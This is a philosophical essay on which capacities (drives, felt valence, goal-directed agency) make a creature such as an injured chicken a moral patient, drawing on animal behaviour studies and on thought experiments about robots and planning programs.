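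A thermostat has all the parts of the loop. If someone sets it to 20°C and the room is at 18°C, the error is two degrees, and the heating runs until the error is gone. Yet hardly anyone thinks we owe a thermostat anything for its own sake. Its simplicity does not seem to explain this, because a large office building has hundreds of loops for temperature, humidity and air flow, and it does not seem to be a patient either.

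A better explanation is that an error in the loop is not bad for the thermostat. If you turn the dial down to 15°C, a room at 18°C goes from being too cold to being too warm, but the thermostat is no better or worse off. A chicken is different because a body temperature of 30°C would kill it whatever its set point was. But plants also regulate themselves in ways that keep them alive, such as by closing the pores in their leaves when they are short of water. Unless we count plants as psychological moral patients, a control loop that serves a biological need is not enough. Someone who thinks drives are a ground of moral patiency would have to add a condition, such as that the animal feels the drive or acts on a belief about how to satisfy it, and moral patiency would then seem to depend mostly on that feeling or belief.

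Real drives are also more complicated than thermostats. According to incentive theories, hunger works largely by making food more attractive. Berridge says these theories have largely replaced the older view that hunger is an unpleasant state and that food is rewarding because it relieves hunger. Rats, for instance, will work for saccharin, although it does nothing to correct a shortage of energy. Incentive theories also fit the experiment with the faces, which had an effect only on people who were already thirsty. So hunger in a chicken does not by itself show that the chicken feels bad.

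### Wanting without liking

Berridge separates reward into two parts, "wanting" and "liking". He puts the words in quotation marks because he means processes in the brain that may or may not be conscious. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a sign of one, exerts on an animal. "Liking" is the immediate positive reaction to getting the reward.

To measure "liking" separately, researchers need a test that doesn't require the animal to want anything. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes one in which researchers put a taste directly into a rat's mouth and record its face. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they get sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they get something bitter. Human babies and other primates have many of the same reactions.

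In the 1980s most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too, until experiments with the taste test changed their minds. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant pathways stop eating and starve unless they are fed through a tube. But they still make the same face as normal rats when sugar reaches their tongues, so they seem to "like" food without "wanting" it.

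Rats can also want food more without liking it more. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more and work harder for it, but their "liking" reactions do not reliably increase. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat much more by electrically stimulating part of their brains. The rats showed no extra facial signs of enjoying the food, and if anything reacted to tastes more negatively.

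Not all measures support separating "liking" from "wanting". A rat drinking sugar water licks in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when the solution is weaker, which suggests that their length reflects how much the rat likes it. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* describes several studies in which drugs that block dopamine also shortened the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. Defenders of the taste test reply that licking also depends on "wanting", because a rat has to approach a spout and choose to lick it. This reply is reasonable, but it means that much of the case for the separation depends on treating rats' facial expressions as a reliable measure of liking.

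According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, decerebrate rats and babies born without most of the cerebrum still make the typical face when they taste something sweet. As with the decerebrate chickens' response to arthritis, we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether they feel anything, so the faces may show only that they register valence without feeling it.

These experiments imply that the injured chicken could lose its drive to get things and still be able to find them good. They also imply that eagerness is imperfect evidence of enjoyment, since a chicken that still rushes to the feeder after its injury may not enjoy the food.

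### Hens that lost interest in mealworms

Researchers have come fairly close to making a chicken that doesn't enjoy its food. *Anticipatory Behavior for a Mealworm Reward in Laying Hens* (2020) tested 80 hens using nalmefene, a drug that blocks the opioid receptors involved in "liking". Some hens got nalmefene once or twice a day for four days, and the others got salt water. Half an hour after the morning injection, the researchers showed each hen five live mealworms in a closed transparent box, then opened it. Hens normally love mealworms and will work for them even when full.

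By the fourth day, at least 90% of the hens that got salt water pecked at the closed box, compared with 22% of those that got nalmefene once a day and 10% of those that got it twice. Nalmefene had no statistically significant effect on how much ordinary feed the hens ate. The researchers concluded that the drug had probably blocked the pleasure of the treat while leaving ordinary hunger intact.

That conclusion is too simple. The hens that got two doses ate an average of 83 grams of feed over the trial, while the other groups averaged between 218 and 281 grams. The difference was not significant (p = 0.114), but it is large enough that the drug may well have reduced ordinary eating too. The hens on nalmefene were also slower to peck at the box on the first day, before the mealworms could have disappointed them. This suggests that the drug affected "wanting" directly, which the researchers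 acknowledge is possible.

Still, these hens did not behave normally. When the researchers later put a spiky yellow ball on their feed trays, none of the hens that had received two daily doses touched it, but half of the hens that were handled as often and given salt water did. If blocking part of the reward system for a few days has such visible effects, a chicken that had permanently lost all valence registration would probably fail many ordinary tests.

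### Pain that does not bother the patient

In humans, pain seems to have two parts that depend on partly different brain systems. As DeGrazia explains, one carries information about where a harmful stimulus is and how strong, while the other registers its unpleasantness and motivates the person to do something about it. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, appear to have lost the second part but kept the first.

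Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body. But when they pricked or pinched her, or struck her with hard objects, she hardly reacted and never tried to get away. She also had trouble understanding language, which makes it harder to know what she felt.

In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues reported six more patients, all of whom had had strokes. They could recognise a painful stimulus as painful, but they did not pull away or get upset. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that they also failed to react to threatening gestures, and that five of them did not react to verbal threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and unworried by this.

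Researchers agree less about the cause. Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, could disconnect the areas that process bodily sensation from those that process emotion. Berthier's patients had damage there, but it often extended into neighbouring regions. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that no later study has replicated the finding that insula damage produces asymbolia. It also describes a patient who still minded pain despite extensive damage to both insulas and to two other regions linked to emotion. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience. An Interoceptive Active Inference Account* proposes instead that the patients feel detached from their pain, as if it were not really happening to them.

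*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at only about thirty, so the evidence is thin. But on either explanation, a person can know that a pin is damaging her hand, and even feel it go in, without its being bad for her in the way pain usually is. If a chicken's pain involved nothing more than this, it would be hard to say why sticking pins in the chicken was cruel.

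Asymbolia also shows how much behaviour depends on registering pain as bad. These patients were obviously not "otherwise normal", and they were in danger of serious injury. But nobody would conclude that they were not moral patients. Their loss concerned pain and threats, and they could presumably still feel lonely or bored, or enjoy a meal.

### What lame chickens choose

Chickens clearly detect damage, and DeGrazia thinks the case that birds are sentient is extremely strong. He looks for six kinds of evidence:

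- nociception;
- a suitable brain;
- protecting injured body parts;
- learning to avoid harmful things;
- a natural opioid system or a response to painkillers;
- trading off harm against other needs.

He finds all of them in birds except the last, for which he knows of no evidence either way. One test is whether a chicken that seems to be in pain will choose food containing a painkiller, since a reflex could explain a limp but could hardly explain that choice.

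Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, gain weight so fast that many go lame. Danbury and colleagues (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, taught lame and healthy broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen. They then offered both feeds together. Lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the higher the proportion of drugged feed they ate.

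This elegant result is often cited, but it may not be reliable. Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues (2016) note in *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* that Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate it in 2011. With only one success and one failure, the choice of feed should not count for much by itself.

Other studies have tested whether painkillers help lame chickens move. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999), lame birds took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course, but only 18 seconds after a dose of carprofen. Healthy birds took about 11 seconds with or without it, so the drug did not simply make chickens faster. Hothersall and colleagues found that carprofen and a similar drug, meloxicam, did not make lame birds cross a barrier in their pen more often. But chickens mildly dislike sitting in water, and lame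 birds given either drug stood in shallow water for longer before sitting down. Knowledge Scotland's *Evidence of pain in broiler chickens* describes research in which meloxicam did not change how moderately lame birds walked or behaved.

Even the positive results have another possible explanation. Carprofen and meloxicam reduce inflammation, so they might loosen a stiff joint without relieving any pain. Hothersall and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using butorphanol, an opioid that does not affect inflammation, but it seemed to make the birds sleepy.

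A study of laying hens avoids this problem better. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, compared 35 hens that had broken their keel (breastbone) with 12 that had not. Each hen spent time in an enclosure of one colour after a dose of butorphanol and in one of another colour after a dose of salt water. Once the drug had worn off, the researchers let the hens choose between the two. Hens with healed fractures preferred the enclosure where they had been given the drug, and the others had no preference. So butorphanol, at least at this dose, was apparently rewarding only to birds that had something for it to relieve.

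Some failures are also what we should expect if chickens choose painkillers for relief. In *Self-administration of an Analgesic Does Not Alleviate Pain in Beak Trimmed Chickens*, carprofen seemed to have no effect on any pain from nerves cut by a light beak trim. Similarly, according to *"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain*, rodents drink more of the opioid fentanyl when they have painful inflammation, but not when they have nerve damage, for which opioids work less well.

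There is good evidence that chickens register some injuries as bad and relief from them as good, mainly from the hens with broken keels, with some support from the lame broilers. This evidence doesn't settle whether they feel any of it. Berridge mentions a study in which cocaine addicts chose infusions of cocaine over salt water even when the dose was too low for them to feel any effect. If people can prefer a drug without feeling what it does, hens might be able to as well.

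The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux goes further and assumes that animals' reactions to threats are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Berridge replies that we have no proof of what other adult humans feel either, so demanding it for animals is a double standard. He is right about proof, but the evidence he cites for unfelt valence gives sceptics a better argument, because it shows that this sort of process can occur without feeling. How much this matters depends on how similar the human cases are to the animal ones. The human examples involve briefly flashed faces and very small doses of a drug. A broken breastbone is a much stronger stimulus, and in humans an injury like that nearly always hurts. So the hens' choices are still good evidence of felt pain, though weaker than if valence were always felt.

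### The argument from interests

Many people think valence is what makes a creature a moral patient. DeGrazia's view suggests the following argument:

1. A creature is a psychological moral patient only if it has interests.
2. It has interests only if things can go well or badly for it, from its own point of view.
3. Things can go well or badly for it in this way only if it can experience them as good or bad.

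A creature without felt valence is therefore not a psychological moral patient. DeGrazia also thinks felt valence is enough to make a creature one, because a creature that can feel good or bad has a quality of life, and so has interests.

It is hard to deny that a chicken must have interests to be a moral patient. If nothing we did could be better or worse for it, we would seem to owe it nothing. We might owe it to a rational being to respect its decisions even when they don't affect its interests, but this would hardly apply to a chicken, and a rational being would normally have an interest in carrying out its decisions anyway.

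The claim that interests require a point of view is more controversial. A drought is bad for an oak tree in an ordinary sense, and starvation would damage a chicken's body whatever the chicken felt. The best defence of the claim is that this sense of "bad for" applies too widely. A tumour thrives in certain conditions, but we don't owe it to the tumour to provide them. To explain why the chicken matters and the tumour doesn't, we need something like a point of view.

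The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a man's wife and friends secretly despise him, but he never finds out and dies happy. Many people think his life went worse than he believed. If so, something can be bad for a person who never experiences it as bad. But the example doesn't show that a creature with no feelings at all could have interests. The man cares about being loved, and this presumably has something to do with how he would feel if he discovered that he wasn't. Beings with desires but no feelings would pose a stronger challenge to the premise, and whether that challenge succeeds depends on what it takes to desire something.

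DeGrazia supports this premise by comparing cases that differ in one respect. A self-driving car has the aim of reaching its destination, but he assumes that it isn't conscious and so can't care whether it gets there. He then imagines a conscious robot that perceives its surroundings, thinks and remembers, but feels nothing good or bad and does not mind being destroyed. He says that this robot has no interests, and that we might admire it as we would a rainbow but could not sympathise with it. If the robot also felt frustrated when it failed and satisfied when it succeeded, he says, it would clearly have interests, even if it could not feel pain.

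This is convincing because adding more perception or memory to the unfeeling robot would not seem to make it wrong to switch it off, while adding frustration would give us some reason to hesitate. The example also shows that the relevant valence is broader than pain. But DeGrazia stipulates that the unfeeling robot desires nothing, so we cannot use the example to judge whether desires would be enough without feelings.

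DeGrazia also asks whether any real animal is like this robot. Bees might be, because they navigate impressively but do not clearly protect their injuries. He suspects that if bees are conscious they have feelings, because a creature that cares about its aims would pursue them better, and evolution has had about 100 million years to produce such creatures. He admits that this is speculative. The main weakness of the argument is that an unfelt process could also make a bee work harder to get home, so natural selection explains why bees would register things as good and bad but not why they would feel them.

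### Whether unfelt valence is enough

Someone could accept most of the argument but replace "experience" in the last premise with "register". On that view, an animal would be a moral patient if it had an internal process that represented events as good or bad for it, even if it never felt anything.

The face experiment counts against this. The volunteers who saw angry faces registered something negative, and it changed what they did. But their mood did not change, and it seems wrong to say that the researchers made them suffer a little. If they had seen a thousand such faces with no effect on how they felt, we might worry about side effects but not about a thousand tiny harms. Unfelt valence does not seem to matter for its own sake, at least in someone who already has feelings.

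This is not conclusive. The reactions were weak and brief, and we judge them against the volunteers' ordinary feelings, which matter much more. An animal whose whole life was guided by unfelt valence would be a different case. Some philosophers would also say that feeling bad is just registering something as bad in a way that affects attention, memory and choice all at once. If they are right, a creature in which valence had all these effects would feel it, so fully developed but unfelt valence would be impossible.

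The most defensible position is that felt valence is a ground of moral patiency, and that valence registration is a precondition for felt valence. It is hard to see how a chicken could feel something as bad if no process inside it represented or treated the thing as bad. But the process could occur without the feeling. So valence registration is good but inconclusive evidence that an animal is sentient, while its absence is very strong evidence that the animal is not.

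### The chicken without valence registration

Suppose the injured chicken no longer registers anything as good or bad. Its nociceptors still work, so it pulls its foot away from a pin. It may still limp, eat from the usual feeder and run from dogs, because reflexes, habits and fixed responses can sustain these behaviours for a while. But apart from habit, it would have no preference between mealworms and sawdust, and it would not learn to prefer a place where it had been given a painkiller.

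This loss should greatly lower our credence, because the limp would no longer be a sign of pain. The chicken might still be conscious, but it would resemble DeGrazia's unfeeling robot, to which nothing matters.

Some credence should remain when felt valence is missing, because it might not be the only ground for moral patiency. Chalmers thinks that his Vulcans are moral patients although they never feel good or bad. However, much of the example's appeal comes from the Vulcans' projects and their ability to think about them, and a chicken has much less of both. Someone who accepts that Vulcans matter could consistently doubt that a chicken without valence does.

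Losing the capacity to feel good or bad is a reason to doubt that an animal is a patient only if the loss is complete and lasting. A chicken with something like pain asymbolia would not mind a broken leg, but it might still enjoy a dust bath and be distressed when it was alone. DeGrazia considers robots that could feel good but never bad, and he still counts them as having moral status. A partial loss changes how we can harm the animal, so we might owe it different treatment, but it is hardly a reason to doubt that the animal is a patient. Nor is a temporary loss, because a hen that cannot enjoy mealworms until tomorrow morning has not lost the capacity to enjoy them.

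### The chicken without hunger

Now suppose the chicken has lost only its hunger. It never looks for food and would starve if its owner did not feed it by hand. In every other way it is like a healthy chicken. It drinks, keeps warm, runs from dogs and chooses the more comfortable perch.

A missing drive should hardly change our credence that the chicken is a moral patient. Some people with damage to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, never feel thirsty and have to drink on a schedule, and no one thinks they matter less. A junglefowl hen loses most of her interest in food for the three weeks or so that she sits on her eggs, but she remains a moral patient throughout. And if the comparison with the thermostat is right, a drive is at most a sign of a ground of moral patiency, not a ground itself, and the chicken still shows plenty of better signs.

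Even losing all its drives would be less serious for a chicken than losing valence registration. The rats without dopamine would not cross a cage to get food, but they still reacted to sugar as if they liked it. A chicken in that state would need constant care, and we would lose much of the behaviour we normally use to judge what it feels. But if it relaxed when someone warmed it and struggled when someone hurt it, things could apparently still go well or badly for it.

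The vet would have to check whether the chicken had lost only its hunger. A chicken might stop eating because it no longer feels the need, or because nothing seems good to it any more. The vet could put a mealworm in its beak to see whether the bird swallows it more readily than something bitter, and check whether it still avoids places where it has been hurt. If it does both, the injury has probably affected only hunger. If it also ignores mealworms, dust baths, other birds and pain, the missing appetite may be the first sign of a much more serious loss.

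## Goal-directed agency

Goal-directed agency means acting because one represents an outcome, wants it, and represents the act as bringing it about. A hen that goes to its feeder to get food is exercising this agency, but one that goes out of habit is not. Some philosophers think that having goals makes a being a moral patient even if it never feels anything. If they are right, a hen that could no longer have pleasant or unpleasant experiences could still be a patient because of its goals. On this view, a hen that lost its goals would lose something that makes it a patient, as well as evidence that it is one.

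### Goals, habits and reflexes

A reflex is a built-in response to a stimulus, such as pulling a foot away from a pin. A habit is a learned response. When an animal is rewarded for doing something in a particular situation, that situation becomes more likely to trigger the same response next time, and eventually it may do so even if the animal no longer wants the reward. For example, someone who has moved house may drive to her old address after work because a familiar junction triggers the turn she used to make, even though she knows she has moved and doesn't want to go there.

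A goal-directed action depends on the outcome's current value to the animal, while a habit depends on the value the outcome had when the animal formed the habit. The two values are usually the same, so to tell these behaviours apart, one has to change the outcome's value and see whether the behaviour changes.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists do this with the outcome-devaluation test, which has three steps:

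1. The animal learns to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for a food pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive. One way is to let the animal eat the pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Another is to let it eat until it wants no more of that food.
3. The animal gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

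Experimenters withhold the food in the last step because, if pressing still produced pellets, the animal could learn from scratch that pressing leads to something nasty, and even an animal acting purely from habit would slow down. Without pellets, the animal has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now disgusting. If it presses less than an animal whose food is still attractive, it was pressing for the food. If it presses just as much but refuses the pellets when offered them, it was pressing out of habit. If it still eats them, the second step may have failed to make them disgusting.

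In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson gave rats two kinds of pellet, one earned by pressing a lever and one delivered whatever the rats did. They then made some rats sick after eating the earned pellets and others sick after eating the free ones, so that each group came to dislike one kind. In the final step, the first group pressed the lever less than the second. Both groups had been ill, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the experiment cannot explain the difference.

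A year later Adams found that practice could remove this effect. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they would not eat. This second result is less secure than the first, at least as a general rule about habits. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that they had tried and failed to produce habits in people through extra practice in five experiments.

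Damage to certain parts of a rat's brain has a similar effect to long practice. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, or to the dorsomedial striatum, deeper inside it, can still learn to press a lever for food. But they keep pressing after the food has lost its value, even though they refuse to eat it. These rats are about as close as any real animal comes to a chicken that has lost only its goal-directed agency. Someone watching them work for food they still wanted would probably notice nothing wrong.

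Goals also seem to depend on valence. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats sick once after they ate a food. The rats still pressed a lever for it unless they had tasted it again before the test. Apparently they had to find the food unpleasant before they stopped wanting it. This suggests that an animal learns what to want partly from how pleasant or unpleasant it finds things when it gets them. If so, an injury that destroyed valence registration would also gradually deprive the animal of sensible goals, because nothing would update its desires.

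### What chickens do

There is much less evidence of this kind about chickens. Björn Forkman reported in 2000 that hens which had learned where to find two foods, and had then eaten their fill of one, tended to go to where they had found the other. They must have remembered which food was where, because hens that knew only that both places were worth visiting would have had no reason to prefer one.

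An animal can be drawn towards a place it associates with food without understanding that going there gets it the food. Wayne Hershberger showed how strong this pull can be in a 1986 experiment. He put young chicks in a runway with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast. The cup got further away when a chick ran towards it, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks kept chasing the cup, even after plenty of chances to learn that this didn't work.

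We can't conclude that chickens never act for the sake of an outcome. Running towards food is so basic a tendency that it may override whatever else a chick knows, and an adult hen might do better with a less natural response, such as pecking a key. Still, we should be less sure that a healthy chicken has goal-directed agency than that it registers injuries as bad. This limits how much the loss of that agency should lower our confidence that a chicken is a patient. If you are 90% confident that a healthy chicken is a patient, but only moderately confident that it ever acts for the sake of an outcome, your confidence that it is a patient can't rest mainly on its goals.

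The psychologist Lori Marino treats a 2005 experiment by Siobhan Abeyesinghe and colleagues as evidence that hens have self-control, a more impressive kind of agency. The hens could choose between a little food after a short wait and much more food after waiting four seconds longer, and they chose to wait longer. The philosopher Kristin Andrews disagrees. In *Chicken minds and moral standing* (2018), she points out that the hens were hungry, had trained a lot with the apparatus, and stood to gain far more in food than they lost in time. An animal that had only learned to associate one option with a large meal would make the same choice.

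Andrews thinks self-control requires judging that one option is better and holding back from an automatic response to get it. Researchers test children by leaving them alone with a marshmallow they can eat now or exchange for two later. Apes have to leave food right in front of them. Children and apes sometimes distract themselves from the food, which suggests they are struggling against an urge to eat it. Nothing in the experiment with the hens suggests a struggle, so Andrews's criticism seems right.

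However, an animal can have goals without having self-control. Someone who always takes the biggest slice of cake is still acting on a desire. Andrews thinks desires are a better basis than self-control for chickens' moral standing. She argues that chickens' preferences, emotions and communication suggest they have desires, and that a being that values what happens to it has moral standing.

### Levels of agency

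"Agent" can mean almost anything that senses its surroundings and responds. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, note that this includes thermostats. They are interested in more demanding kinds of agency, which they call "robust". Adding the simpler cases below these gives a rough ladder:

- A thermostat or a maple tree tends towards some state. The maple grows towards light and seals off its wounds, but it does not represent light or healing as something to aim for.
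- A planning program represents a future state and works out a series of steps that leads to it.
- An intentional agent has beliefs, desires and intentions, which together produce its behaviour.
- A reflective agent also has attitudes towards its own beliefs and desires. It might want a cigarette and wish it didn't.
- A rational agent can also ask whether its beliefs, desires and actions are justified, and adopt principles to live by.

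Basl, the source of the maple example, allows that things without consciousness can have interests, but thinks that only the interests of conscious beings give us moral reasons. On that view, we owe a maple nothing even though drought is bad for it.

The planning program is a harder case because it does something much more like what we do. Coefficient Giving's report on moral patienthood, by Luke Muehlhauser, discusses a program that plays the video game Super Mario. Mario dodges bullets, jumps over pits, stamps on some enemies, avoids stamping on those with spikes and chooses between several routes. All this comes from a method called A* search (pronounced "A star"). The program simulates what would happen if Mario ran, jumped or shot a fireball, then what could happen after that, and so on. It gives each simulated position *n* a score:

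*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g*(*n*) is the cost of reaching that position, such as the time it takes, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the remaining cost to reach the goal. The program keeps exploring from whichever position has the lowest total. Once it finds a good enough route, Mario takes the first steps along it, and the program plans again.

This program would do well on a version of the devaluation test. If a programmer moved the goal from the end of the level to a coin halfway along, Mario would head for the coin as soon as the program next made a plan, without needing hundreds of attempts to unlearn an old habit. In this respect the program is more flexible than Adams's overtrained rats. But Muehlhauser doesn't think the program is a moral patient, and hardly anyone would disagree. So we can use the devaluation test to show that an animal acts on a representation of an outcome,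 but acting this way is not enough to make something a moral patient.

The Mario program may just be too simple, so Muehlhauser tries adding features to the hero of another game, which has to get past enemies to an exit. He lets it plan its own route, then restricts it to what it can see, so that it has to explore. Next he gives it damage detectors, a reflex that moves it away from harm, a health score and a "brain" that receives signals from the detectors. At each stage he still thinks the hero is not a patient. He begins to worry only when he imagines a program too complicated for him to follow, or one that seems to capture the details of his own experience, and neither worry has much to do with agency in particular.

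### What is missing from the program

Someone who thinks agency is a ground of patiency will probably say that the game hero has no real desires. Programmers sometimes call components of their systems beliefs, desires and intentions, but calling a component a desire doesn't show that it is one, and it is hard to say what would make it one.

*Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of the "radio man", who is simply disposed to turn on every radio he finds off. He doesn't enjoy it or think any good will come of it. We could call this disposition a desire, and it might explain why his hand moves, but it doesn't make sense of what he does. It is also hard to feel that we would be letting him down if we hid the radios.

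Quinn thinks the man lacks a belief that turning on radios is good in some way. Declan Smithies thinks the man lacks feelings, such as being pleased at the thought of a radio playing. Mogensen thinks that either would be enough to make the man's behaviour intelligible. This is plausible, since people sometimes act only because they think they ought to, and sometimes only because they feel like it.

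But a chicken almost certainly has no beliefs about what is worth doing. If its desires are more than the radio man's disposition, this is probably because it finds some things attractive and others unpleasant. So for a chicken, the kind of desire that might matter seems to depend on valence. We can't rule out that an elaborate enough set of unfelt dispositions would also count as a desire, but making the game hero more elaborate did not seem to help.

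### The case for agency without feeling

There are two main arguments that a being with goals but no feelings could be a moral patient. One is that its life can go well or badly, and the other is that it deserves respect even if its life can't.

Nicolas Delon's *Agential value* takes the first approach. He agrees with DeGrazia that moral patients must be beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, but denies that this requires sentience. In his view, an agent benefits when it achieves its aims and is harmed when something thwarts them. It can also benefit from exercising its agency, for instance by exploring, playing or making a decision. A creature might therefore have a good or bad life without feeling anything. An example would be a chicken that had lost all feeling but still pursued food, shelter and company.

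Long and colleagues give a similar reason for taking agency seriously. On one well-known theory of welfare, your life goes better when you get what you want and worse when you don't, whether or not you notice. This explains why many people think we can harm the dead, for example by ignoring their wishes about their property. Long and colleagues, writing about AI systems, claim only that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough for moral patiency. They also suggest that consciousness and agency might be enough together, even if neither is enough alone.

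Mogensen takes the second approach. He imagines Artemis, who might be a robot or an alien. She thinks about what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worthwhile, understands her situation and acts on her conclusions. Nobody has manipulated her into holding her values. But she never feels pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. Mogensen thinks that nothing can benefit or harm Artemis, but that we could still wrong her by interfering with her choices.

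His main argument for this is that we already owe people duties that aren't about their welfare. If your vegan housemate is making a lentil stew, it would be wrong to slip in a little meat, even if she would never taste it and the protein would help her look after her sick mother. It would be wrong because it overrides a decision that is hers to make. Mogensen sees no reason why this duty should depend on her also being able to feel good or bad.

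This is a good argument about Artemis, but it does not apply to the chicken, which has no convictions about how to live. Hiding a vitamin in its feed is at worst a small nuisance, not an insult to its judgement. Of these two approaches, only Delon's could make the chicken's goals a ground of patiency.

### Phenumb

Peter Carruthers invented a character called Phenumb to test whether frustrated desires matter when they come with no feelings. Phenumb is conscious and can say which of his projects are most important to him. But he feels no pleasure when he succeeds or disappointment when he fails. He only comes to believe that he has or hasn't got what he wanted, and that it was worth trying.

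Carruthers thinks Phenumb obviously deserves moral concern. If Phenumb has worked hard at something and it fails, we should feel sympathy for him, and if he asks for help with a project, we should be inclined to give it. Carruthers concludes that frustration harms an agent mainly because it thwarts what the agent is trying to do, and that the accompanying feelings matter much less.

Muehlhauser at first agreed, but on reflection he leans towards thinking that Phenumb is not a patient, provided Phenumb has no good or bad experiences of any kind. Carruthers's Phenumb, however, sees and hears as vividly as we do and can feel pain. Most people who base moral status on sentience would therefore accept that he is a patient, because someone could hurt him, and they could explain some of our sympathy for him in the same way. To test agency alone, we have to remove his pains and pleasures too, and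 then it is much less obvious whether he is a patient.

According to Carruthers, people hesitate because they fail to sympathise with an unfelt disappointment and wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. We sympathise with someone by imagining being in her position, and we can only imagine states that feel like something.

This may be partly right, but the same limitation could produce the opposite mistake. When we picture Phenumb working for years on a project that collapses, we probably imagine that he is disappointed, because we would be, and then sympathize with him over a feeling he doesn't have. Since imagination could mislead us in either direction, we can't settle the matter with this example alone. Muehlhauser also asks why his game hero wouldn't meet Carruthers's standard if it stored a record that an obstacle had blocked its goal. Carruthers would presumably deny that this record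 was a belief about a frustrated desire, but he would then need to explain what was missing.

### Vulcans

Chalmers's Vulcans are a better test because they also lack felt pain. They are conscious and have projects, but they have no good or bad feelings. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill them for a trivial benefit, and Mogensen agrees. In Mogensen's version of the example, someone kills large numbers of them to give a hamster a juicy berry.

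One response, which Mogensen attributes to Smithies, is that killing Vulcans would be wrong only because others value them. Mogensen answers that killing them for the hamster's sake still seems wrong in an imagined world where no sentient being values them.

Chalmers thinks consciousness gives a being moral status, which would explain why Vulcans are patients. Mogensen objects with the example of an animal fixed to the sea bed whose whole mental life is a single low, muffled tone, which it finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The animal is conscious, but it doesn't seem to matter much more than an unconscious organism growing next to it. Mogensen concludes that Vulcans matter because they are autonomous.

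If he is right, we can learn little from the example about simpler agents. A Vulcan stripped of everything a chicken lacks would have no projects or opinions about its life, and it couldn't ask you to leave it alone. It would see some grain, represent pecking as a way to get it, and peck, without caring about the grain or anything else. Killing this creature to save an hour's drive doesn't seem monstrous, or at least not because of anything we would be doing to it. We can sympathise with beings that don't resemble us, as we do with a chicken that has a broken leg but no projects. This counts against a reply that a supporter of Delon could make, that we are biased towards beings like ourselves.

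### Goals that nobody minds about

The obvious reply to Delon is that a frustrated goal matters only to a being that can mind the frustration. When a chess program loses its queen, it is less likely to win, but nothing seems to have gone wrong for it.

Mogensen, who disagrees with Delon about welfare, defends this reply more fully. He starts from the popular idea that what is good for someone has to resonate with her. If a being never responds to anything with feeling, nothing resonates with it, and so nothing can be good for it.

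Dale Dorsey tries to separate resonance from feeling with the example of Stan, a burnt-out lawyer who believes he would be better off in a small town near his family. Stan is too exhausted to feel anything at the prospect, but he still seems to value it. Mogensen replies that Stan is probably still disposed to enjoy small-town life and that his exhaustion is hiding this. To check, he changes the example so that Stan is full of energy, loves the noise of the city and becomes glum whenever he visits the small town, but still sincerely believes that living there would be best for him. Mogensen thinks that in this version Stan is wrong about what would be best for him.

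The revised story shows persuasively that wanting or endorsing something doesn't guarantee that it would be good for you. It doesn't quite prove that a being without feelings has no welfare, because Stan's unhappiness in the town counts against moving there, and a being without feelings could never be unhappy. But the other cases that supporters of unfelt harm rely on also involve people who could mind such things, even if they never found out. The dead woman whose will we ignore cared about her house when she was alive, and the husband whose wife secretly despised him cared about being loved.

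Mogensen raises the worry that counting only conscious beings' interests would be a kind of prejudice. If a conscious being and a non-conscious one suffer the same setback, why should we care about only one of them? This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Basl, thinks both have interests. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks the non-conscious being has no interests, because on that view the two have not suffered the same setback.

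None of this makes it certain that goals without feelings are worthless. Philosophers who have thought carefully about the question disagree, and it would be reasonable to give Delon's view some credence, though fairly little for an animal with goals as simple as a chicken's.

### Whether sentience requires agency

In *The Agency Account of Moral Status* (2017), Marc Wilcox argues that agency is the only ground of moral status and that every sentient being is an agent. If he is right, a being can't have feelings without having goals, although we have treated the two as separable so far. By agency he means the capacity to act on motivating reasons, which doesn't require language or conscious deliberation. He argues first that sentience involves desires, because a pleasant sensation involves the satisfaction of a desire, and then that a creature with desires has what it needs to act for reasons.

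If this is right, no injury could remove a chicken's agency and leave it sentient. If we learned that an injured chicken had only habits left, we would know that it could no longer suffer, and our credence that it was a moral patient should drop sharply.

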